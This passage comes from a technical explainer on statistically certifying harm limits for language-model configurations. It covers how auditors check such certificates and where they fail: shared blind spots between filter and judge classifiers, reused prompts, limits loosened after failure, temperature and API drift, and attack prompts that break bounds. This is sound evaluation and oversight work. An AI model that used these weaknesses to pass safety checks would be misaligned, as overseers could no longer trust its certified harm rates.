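where p is the probability that the unmodified model answers a prompt safely, and the average is over the prompts behind safe replies. If p is 0.95 for every prompt and c is 0.5, the bound is 0.05/0.95, or 5.3 percent. Real estimates are imperfect, so Einbinder and colleagues also give a way to set c from a sample of safe replies.

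In tests on Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 E4B, the new method was about as helpful as three alternatives at a given level of safety, and sometimes more helpful. Its replies also stayed closer to the original model's. Among safe outputs, the new method showed no significant loss of helpfulness, while the alternatives lost some because they intervened more often.

Large safety gains still required many interventions. In one set of tests, the filter could disturb up to 45 percent of safe replies to requests from the Anthropic dataset, and the share of harmless replies rose from 84 to 93.5 percent. On another dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, the limit was 85 percent, and the share rose from 76 to 93.5 percent. A disturbed reply is not necessarily worse. The same Llama model supplied the safety labels for training the classifier and judged the final replies, which may make the results look better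 than they are.

The method does not certify a harm limit, but a team could do so by treating c as another setting in its configurations and running the usual harm test on the complete system. The team would then have one guarantee about harm and another about needless interventions.

Training can also make a model's caution adjustable. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) train one model that takes a risk level as an input, so a deployer can ask for more caution without retraining. Their motivation is that excessive caution can reduce helpfulness in low-risk uses such as creative writing. In experiments on Pythia models and Llama 3.1 8B, the single model performed comparably to models trained for one risk level each. They compute CVaR over the possible replies to each prompt and then average it over prompts, so it differs from the team's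 measure. The training gives no certificate, and each risk level would be a new configuration to test.

None of these papers measures how much helpfulness a large current model loses under a certified tail limit. A team has to estimate that from its own helpfulness-harm frontier.

### Choosing the limit after seeing the price

A deployer may want to know how much helpfulness would be lost under a limit α before fixing it. A certified frontier shows the most helpful certified configuration for every possible limit, so the deployer can compare them before choosing. Choosing the limit this way requires bounds that hold for all the limits at once.

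To bound the quantile at a fixed β = 0.95, the team sorts each configuration's scores. With 4,000 prompts and 200 configurations, it takes the 3,847th lowest score as an upper bound on that configuration's quantile. This is the Bonferroni test with its mark of 153, expressed as a bound. All 200 bounds hold together with probability at least 95 percent, so a limit chosen after seeing the scores is as valid as one chosen beforehand.

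Suppose four configurations remain after the team drops every one that another beats on both the bound and helpfulness:

| Configuration | Upper bound on the 0.95 quantile | Measured helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.04 | 0.61 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| D | 0.31 | 0.77 |

At a limit of 0.10, the team can deploy B. Raising the limit to 0.16 gains 0.05 in helpfulness, but raising it further to 0.31 gains only another 0.02. A deployer can reasonably decide that C is worth its extra harm and D is not. It should still write down beforehand the highest limit it would accept, because the frontier shows how much helpfulness each limit allows but can't determine how much harm users should have to tolerate.

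The filter chains reduce the multiple-testing correction less when the team considers every harm limit. For a single limit, fixed-sequence testing works because only one threshold in each chain, the first that breaks the limit, can cause a false certificate. That might be the third threshold for a limit of 0.05 and the sixth for 0.10. Across all limits, each of the ten thresholds can wrongly pass, so the team must correct for all 200 configurations.

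If the team names four possible limits in advance, it has 4 × 20 = 80 chain tests and a mark of 156 replies, compared with 161 for a single limit and 153 for complete freedom to choose the limit. On the invented six-configuration frontier, complete freedom raises the helpfulness lost to limited data from 0.047 to 0.059.

If the team also wants to choose β afterwards, or to switch from a quantile to CVaR, it needs the looser bands described earlier, with δ divided among the configurations.

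### The winner's helpfulness on fresh prompts

In the earlier example with 20 candidates and 4,000 prompts, the winner's measured helpfulness is biased upward by about 0.009, which is small compared with most of the helpfulness losses from limited data described above. But the bias grows when the team measures helpfulness on fewer prompts, and would be about 0.04 with 200 prompts.

The bias also distorts estimates of how much helpfulness the team loses by imposing the limit. Suppose all 200 configurations are equally helpful, their results are independent, and the team certifies 20 of them. The team then loses no helpfulness. But the highest measured helpfulness among all 200 exceeds the highest among the 20, on average, by about 0.004 with 4,000 prompts and 0.02 with 200 prompts, so a team that compares the two values would wrongly conclude that the limit reduces helpfulness.

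Scoring the chosen configuration on new prompts removes the bias. If helpfulness scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, the team can use 1,000 new prompts to estimate the configuration's helpfulness to within about 0.019 at 95 percent confidence. To measure how much helpfulness the limit sacrifices, the team should run the best configuration with the limit and the best one without it on the same new prompts. If their scores have a correlation of 0.7, the estimated difference is accurate to within 0.014, compared with 0.026 for two separate samples of 1,000.

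A team that used Pareto testing can estimate helpfulness on the test half of its data, which is nearly fresh. The exploration half fixed the list of configurations and their order, and the test half affects the choice only through its harm results. The helpfulness estimate can therefore be biased only if easy prompts make a configuration look both safer and more helpful. This bias is usually much smaller than the bias from picking the configuration with the highest helpfulness score.

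### Mixing certified configurations

A deployer may want to split requests randomly between certified configurations, for example to compare them in live use. Any such mixture also meets the limit if the limit is on a mean or a quantile, but a mixture can exceed a limit on CVaR even when each configuration meets it.

If the limit is on mean harm, the mixture's mean harm is a weighted average of the configurations' mean harms, which are all at most α, so it is at most α too. If the limit is on a quantile, at least a share β of each configuration's replies have harm at or below α, so the same is true of any mixture of them.

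CVaR behaves differently. Take β = 0.9 and two configurations:

- Every reply of configuration A has a harm score of 0.5. Its worst tenth averages 0.5.
- Configuration B gives a reply with a score of 1 in 5 percent of cases and a score of 0 otherwise. Half of its worst tenth scores 1 and half scores 0, which also averages 0.5.

In an equal mixture, 2.5 percent of replies score 1, 50 percent score 0.5 and the rest score 0. The worst tenth is the 2.5 percent that score 1 plus 7.5 percent that score 0.5, so the CVaR is (0.025 × 1 + 0.075 × 0.5) / 0.10 = 0.625. The mixture therefore exceeds a limit of 0.5, even though each configuration meets that limit on its own.

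When B is used alone, the worst tenth of its replies includes harmless ones. In the mixture, A's replies take their place. Sending about 95 percent of requests to B raises the CVaR to 0.737, which is higher than with an equal split.

For a fixed threshold t, the Rockafellar-Uryasev bound on CVaR is an average plus a constant, so its value for a mixture of configurations is the weighted average of its values for the separate configurations. If the bound is at most α for every configuration at the same t, then every mixture has a CVaR of at most α.

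In the example, A reaches 0.5 only at t = 0.5, and B reaches it only at t = 0. With t = 0.5 for both, the values are 0.5 for A and 0.75 for B, and their average equals the equal mixture's value of 0.625. The shared t that gives the lowest common limit is about 0.474. It certifies both configurations at 0.737, which is also the CVaR of the worst mixture, so the repair raises the limit no more than necessary.

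A team that may want to mix configurations should therefore choose a single t from exploration data and use it in every CVaR test. If the tests use different thresholds, each certificate is still valid for its own configuration, but the certificates do not cover mixtures.

All of this assumes that the choice of configuration does not depend on the request. If the software sends medical questions to one configuration and coding questions to another, each configuration receives a different distribution of prompts than the team tested it on, and even the results for means and quantiles no longer apply.

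With a quantile limit, mixing configurations can also recover some of the helpfulness lost to the limit. On the invented frontier, sending a random 21 percent of requests to configuration 6 and the rest to configuration 5 raises average helpfulness from 0.75 to about 0.765, with just under 5 percent of replies scoring above 0.10. Because configuration 6 breaks the limit by itself, the team has to fix the proportions before the test and certify the mixture as its own configuration.

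## How to check a certificate and where it fails

An auditor who is told only that the 95 percent harm quantile is at most 0.10, with 95 percent confidence, cannot check the claim. It could describe one configuration tested once on fresh traffic, or the luckiest of several hundred configurations tested on the same prompts used to tune them.

### What the report must contain

| Item | What the auditor needs |
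|---|---|
| Configurations | Every one that anybody scored, including abandoned prompts, filters and judges |
| Dates | When the team fixed the list, the test order, α, β and δ, and when it first saw calibration scores |
| Prompts | Their source and period, the sampling method, the number of separate users or conversations, and which prompts served for search and which for testing |
| Counts | Prompts, replies per prompt and replies above 0.10, as whole numbers |
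| Test and correction | For example, an exact binomial test with Bonferroni over 200 configurations |
| Scorer | Its name, version and threshold, and how often it agrees with people on similar replies |
| System | The model version, system prompt, decoding settings, filter threshold and any limit on retries |
| Outcome | The whole certified set, and any earlier attempt that certified nothing |

The auditor can redo the test from the counts in a minute. If 170 of 4,000 replies scored above 0.10, the binomial p-value is about 0.015, which is low enough to pass a Bonferroni correction over three configurations but not four. If the team listed 200 configurations, the claim fails unless they tested them in a valid fixed order.

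Published safety reports rarely allow this. In a preliminary review of nine disclosures about leading models, Kaur (2026, *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*) found only one harm rate with both an exact numerator and an exact denominator. Kaur also proposes that developers register harm categories and decision rules before they test. The team could do this by giving a dated file to an outside party before anyone scores a calibration reply.

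### The same prompts in the search and the test

The luck that helps a configuration win a search carries over to the test if the same prompts return.

In the earlier case, all 200 configurations put 5.5 percent of replies above 0.10, and their results are independent. The team picks the configuration with the fewest replies above 0.10 on 2,000 search prompts, then tests it on 2,000 prompts at the 5 percent level. It passes 0.35 percent of the time if all the test prompts are fresh, roughly 8 percent if half come from the search, and 51 percent if all do.

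The auditor should match record identifiers between the two sets, because comparing scores is a much weaker check. In the half-and-half case, the winner would average 41 replies above 0.10 on the reused prompts and 55 on the new ones, a gap of only about 1.5 standard errors.

It is a fault for the same logged record to appear in both samples. Identical text alone doesn't prove this has happened, because popular requests recur in real traffic and two independent samples will both contain them. Deleting every repeated text would leave the test with too few common requests. The repair is to drop only the shared records and retest on the rest. If 1,000 prompts remain, the mark for one configuration is 38.

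### Prompts that come in clusters

The binomial test treats each prompt as an independent draw. If the team sampled 400 conversations and took ten messages from each, it has fewer than 4,000 independent observations, because a conversation that produces one bad reply is more likely to produce another.

Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, the variance of an estimate divided by the variance it would have under simple random sampling. For clusters of m prompts it is approximately

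1 + (m − 1)ρ

where ρ is the correlation between two results from the same cluster. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the average cluster size works reasonably well for m when sizes differ. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so the 4,000 prompts carry about as much information as 2,100 independent ones.

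That has a large effect on the tail probabilities, even though it sounds minor. A configuration exactly at the limit now produces 177 or fewer replies above 0.10 in about 12 percent of samples instead of 5 percent. At the Bonferroni mark of 153, its chance of passing is about 0.5 percent instead of 0.025 percent, or 20 times too high. The mark would have to fall from 177 to roughly 169 for one configuration, and from 153 to roughly 138 for 200 configurations.

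Real design effects can be much larger. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, analysed Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The correct standard error was 3.05 times the naive one, a design effect of about 9.3. On RACE-H, another reading test, the ratio was only 1.10.

Several replies to one prompt also form a cluster. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which individuals language models name in their answers, collected 20 answers per prompt and found a within-prompt correlation of 0.258, so its 2,400 answers gave about as much information as 407 independent ones. Neither study measured harm, so the auditor has to estimate ρ from the team's own scores.

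Sampling several replies per prompt causes a second confusion, between the share of prompts that get a bad reply and the share of replies that are bad. Kaur's example is the model card for Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023. Anthropic sampled five replies to each of 328 prompts and reported four prompts with at least one reply worse than a fixed refusal. That gives a 95 percent interval of 0.33 to 3.09 percent for the share of such prompts. Users receive individual replies, but the reported numbers aren't enough to calculate the share of replies that are bad.

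A report that gives the number of prompts but not the number of conversations, users or templates is a sign of clustering. If the identifiers exist, the auditor can check whether bad replies cluster more than expected by chance. The cleanest fix is to draw a new sample, choosing conversations in proportion to their length and taking at most one message from each. If each conversation supplied the same number of prompts, the team can instead treat each conversation's share of replies above 0.10 as one observation and apply the betting test to those shares. Kaur warns against putting the reduced sample size into the exact binomial formula, which assumes a whole number of independent trials.

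### One classifier as both filter and judge

If the same classifier filters and scores the replies, and the filter threshold is 0.10 or lower, the count of replies scoring above 0.10 is always zero. Harmful replies that the classifier misses pass the filter and are then scored as harmless. Abdulkadir acknowledges this shared blind spot in the guardrail study.

This failure is visible in a plot of the scores, which stop abruptly at the filter's threshold. Using a different judge, as already recommended, only partly fixes it, because different judges make many of the same mistakes. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev, a commercial judge that returns a probability of harm, on 267 replies that people had labelled harmful. Jev confidently passed 30 of them. Llama Guard 3, an open classifier, missed 15 of the same 30, but would have missed only about three if the two models'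 errors were independent. If the team filtered with one and judged with the other, the judge might detect only half of the harm that got through. A configuration with 8 percent of its replies over the limit would then appear to have 4 percent, or 160 replies in 4,000, and would pass because 160 is below the mark of 161 for the filter chains.

A panel of judges has the same weakness. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) looked at 319 comparisons that a majority of judges got wrong in RewardBench, a set of paired replies. Removing one group of judges with correlated errors corrected the majority's choice in 104 of these comparisons.

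High agreement between judges on easy cases is also poor evidence that they are reliable. In *MUSE* (2026), the main judge and WildGuard, an independent classifier, agreed on 98.3 percent of 1,175 replies to direct requests. Elsewhere, WildGuard flagged 59 percent of replies as harmful, while the main judge flagged 35 percent, or 69 percent if partial compliance counted. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) compared seven judges using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. One pair scored 0.668 and another 0.033.

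People therefore need to read and rate a random sample of the replies that both the filter and the judge passed, because reading only flagged replies would reveal false alarms but no misses. The team can use those ratings in the bias-corrected test described earlier.

### A temperature that differs from the tested one

Evaluators like temperature 0 because it makes results easier to reproduce, but products often run at higher temperatures. Suppose that at temperature 1, one prompt in five has a 30 percent chance of drawing a harmful reply and the rest have none, so the overall harm rate is 6 percent. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most likely next word, and if that leads to a harmless reply on all those prompts, the measured rate is zero. Testing at temperature 0 can also overstate harm, because a prompt that draws a harmful reply 70 percent of the time may do so every time.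 Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, since doing so can change the average score.

*The Instability of Safety* (2025) measured how often models switch between refusing and complying when the same prompt is run again. The average flip rate was 7.8 percent at temperature 0 and 19.4 percent at temperature 1. It concludes that a single run misclassifies 7.6 percent of prompts. The team's test estimates a share of replies and needs only one reply per prompt, so these flips do not bias it as long as it uses the settings being certified.

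The auditor can find a mismatch by comparing the generation log with the live configuration. Without access to either, the auditor can send the same prompts to the product several times and check whether the replies vary as much as the stored ones. If the temperatures differ, the team has to generate new replies, because no formula converts a result from one temperature to another. Zollo and colleagues allow a mixture of temperatures, as long as the product uses the same mixture.

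### A model that changes behind its interface

A team that rents a model through a provider's interface may not know what it is running. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, checked 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models in summer 2024. At eleven of them, the distribution of replies differed from that of the weights Meta had released. Providers may compress a model to save money, or fine-tune it. According to *API-TAIL* (2026), the software that runs a model can change its outputs even when the weights and decoding settings stay fixed.

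A model name without a dated version is a warning sign in a report. The team can fix this by pinning a version, storing the calibration replies, and comparing them with new replies to the same prompts at regular intervals. Gao and colleagues' test detected a median of 77.4 percent of the distortions they tried, with about ten replies per prompt, so a test that detects no change is weak reassurance. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) sets out the null hypothesis in this kind of test as no change, and failing to reject it doesn't establish that the model is the same. A detected change doesn't show that harm has risen either, so the team needs to rerun the harm test on fresh prompts to find out.

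The judge can change too. When Jev moved to a new version, Lee and colleagues rescored 4,324 stored items for 14 cents and found that the two versions agreed on 98.2 to 99.3 percent of each dataset. But at 1.8 percent disagreement, the versions would differ on 72 of 4,000 replies, which could raise a comfortable count of 130 to 202.

### An empty set and then a looser limit

Suppose a team tests 20 filter chains at α = 0.10 and none certifies a configuration. The team then tries 0.12, 0.14 and 0.16, and one configuration passes at 0.16. Each run has a 5 percent error rate, so the combined error rate of the four runs can reach 20 percent.

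A report that mentions only the last run will appear valid. The auditor should be suspicious of an odd limit such as 0.16, a limit dated after the scores, or a count exactly at the passing threshold, which is what results if someone moved the limit just far enough to pass. In an honest report, the team gives the original limit and says that nothing passed. To find which limits its data support, the team can validly use the simultaneous bounds from the certified frontier. Otherwise it can improve the system and test again on new prompts, as Zollo and colleagues recommend when no prompt passes.

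### Repeating the whole procedure

Many of these faults sit in code or in habits that a written report describes wrongly. An auditor with a large pool of scored replies, say 40,000 prompts under every configuration, can test the procedure itself:

1. Compute each configuration's share of replies above 0.10 over the whole pool, and treat that as its true share.
2. Split off 4,000 prompts at random and run everything on them: search, ordering, tests and final choice.
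3. Record a violation if the certified set contains any configuration whose true share is over 5 percent.
4. Repeat with new random splits and count the violations.

Judging against the whole pool avoids the noise that small test sets added to several of the experiments described earlier. The number of trials also matters. Zollo and colleagues used 100 random trials to check their bounds on a code-writing task, but with that many, a procedure whose real error rate is 10 percent produces fewer than ten violations 45 percent of the time. With 1,000 trials, the same procedure almost always produces 65 or more violations, while one with an error rate of exactly 5 percent does so only about 2 percent of the time.

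Finding no violations may only mean that no configuration was close to the limit. The auditor should move the limit until several configurations barely break it, and run an uncorrected procedure alongside the corrected one as a control. With 200 borderline configurations and a correlation of 0.5, the uncorrected procedure should fail in about 65 percent of repetitions. If it doesn't, the check is too weak to show that the corrected procedure works.

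An auditor who can't get a pool of that size can treat the team's own 4,000 prompts as the population and draw samples of 4,000 from them with replacement. The guarantee is supposed to hold for any distribution, including the uniform distribution over those prompts.

The check is good at exposing coding errors, missing corrections, an order learned from test data, and large-sample approximations that fail. It can't expose a biased judge or a pool unlike real traffic, since both affect every split equally. It also can't reproduce a person's decision to rewrite a prompt after reading the failures. If the auditor splits message by message, the check misses clustering because each conversation lands on both sides. In the example with ten messages per conversation, the check would then show an error rate near 5 percent when the real one is 12. Splitting by conversation fixes this. Even if the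 procedure has a perfect record, the auditor still can't tell whether this particular certificate came from one of the unlucky samples.

### Harms too rare to count

For a severe harm, such as working instructions for a weapon, a deployer might want a rate below 1 in 10,000. The best possible result is a sample with no harmful replies. If the true rate is p, a sample of n prompts gives that result with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which must be at most δ for one configuration. At p = 1/10,000 and δ = 0.05, this takes 29,956 prompts. Under Bonferroni, it takes about 83,000 with 200 configurations and about 60,000 with 20 filter chains. A limit ten times stricter needs ten times as many prompts.

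These figures are minimums because they assume that testing produces no harmful replies. A configuration with half the allowed rate has only a 22 percent chance of getting through 29,956 prompts without one. To have an 80 percent chance of getting through 83,000, a configuration's true rate must be about 1 in 370,000. Allowing one harmful reply raises the number of prompts needed for a single configuration to about 47,400.

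The team's 4,000 prompts produced no severe replies. This supports an upper limit on the severe-reply rate of 0.075 percent for a configuration named in advance and 0.21 percent for one chosen from 200. In a million replies, those limits allow about 750 and 2,070 severe ones. Public benchmarks are smaller. AdvBench has 520 prompts, and Kaur calculates that a model with a true rate of 1 in 10,000 would give no severe replies on it 95 percent of the time.

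*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* shows the same limit for repeated sampling from a single prompt. In its main comparisons, plain sampling with a budget of 1,000 generated words or word parts found nothing harmful, and its upper bounds on the probability of harm ranged from about 4 to 28 percent. Those upper bounds correspond to only 11 to 95 replies, so a larger budget would have tightened them considerably. But the lower bound stays at zero until sampling produces a harmful reply, and a single harmful reply raises both bounds sharply.

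With the same budget, the paper's guided search usually found harmful outputs and proved that their probability was above zero, with lower bounds ranging from about one in a million to almost zero. A lower bound can refute a claim that a model never produces some output, but certifying a low rate requires an upper bound. The result also depends on how harmful outputs are identified, which several of the experiments did with a list of forbidden words.

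For rare harms, a skilled attack is usually more informative than a larger sample. In an illustrative calculation, Kaur assumes that an attack campaign succeeds against 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of acceptable ones. One failed campaign then provides as much evidence as about 4,400 prompts that produce no harm, for deciding whether harm occurs on 1 in 1,000 prompts or half that. The team would have to measure the 90 percent success rate on a model known to be unsafe. It must also count the whole campaign as one trial, however many prompts the attackers sent, because each attempt builds on the last.

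### When deployment does not match the calibration data

The broadest objection to certificates is that their central condition is never true. Users change what they ask, attackers search for whatever the team didn't sample, and the harm score is only a stand-in for harm. Kaur points out that a clean result on one distribution of prompts puts no upper limit on harm under another unless some assumption links the two. All the harm may come from prompts that the test almost never samples but users send constantly.

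The measurements support the objection. Kaur found that the prompts within AdvBench and within HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, were more than three times as similar to each other as to 9,089 real user queries, though those queries represent ordinary use, not attacks. Zollo and colleagues used ordinary prompts to bound a chatbot's median toxicity at 0.00078. On prompts written by people trying to provoke harm, the median was 0.00083, so the bound failed. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) cites an audit of safety judges' scores against 6,642 human-verified labels, in which the judges got substantially worse as the data shifted.

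Defenders reply that a conditional guarantee still limits which candidate a team can select. Farzaneh and Simeone take the list of candidates as given and ask what finite calibration data can establish about the one selected. A team with a valid test still faces the same mismatch, but it at least knows that its choice met the limit on a stated population. Without the test, it would also have to account for sampling error.

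That argument is right about ordinary traffic. Next month's questions mostly resemble this month's, and a team that resamples and has people check the scores can keep the gap small. The argument is much weaker against attackers, especially because the most helpful configuration that passes is usually close to the limit. Suppose 4 percent of its replies score above 0.10 on ordinary prompts. If attack prompts succeed 90 percent of the time, they need to make up only 1.2 percent of traffic to break the 5 percent limit.

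If the team can describe the shift and has unscored prompts from the new population, it can reweight its old scores. Zollo and colleagues did this with nearly 39,000 attack prompts and got a bound of 0.0154, which held but was almost 19 times the measured value. The method assumes that future attacks resemble the collected ones.

The easier repair is to certify a stricter limit than the one required. If the team certifies that at most 3.5 percent of replies exceed 0.10, the 5 percent limit still holds when any 1.5 percent of traffic is replaced by prompts that always produce harm. For a single configuration on 4,000 prompts, this lowers the mark for replies above 0.10 from 177 to 120. Some helpful configurations will fail as a result, but the auditor will know how much traffic can differ from the test prompts before the certificate may no longer hold.

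An auditor should accept the claim only for the prompts tested, the period they came from, the judge used for scoring, and the version of the model tested. With those limits, the claim is useful evidence for choosing among configurations, but it provides almost no evidence about what a determined attacker can extract.
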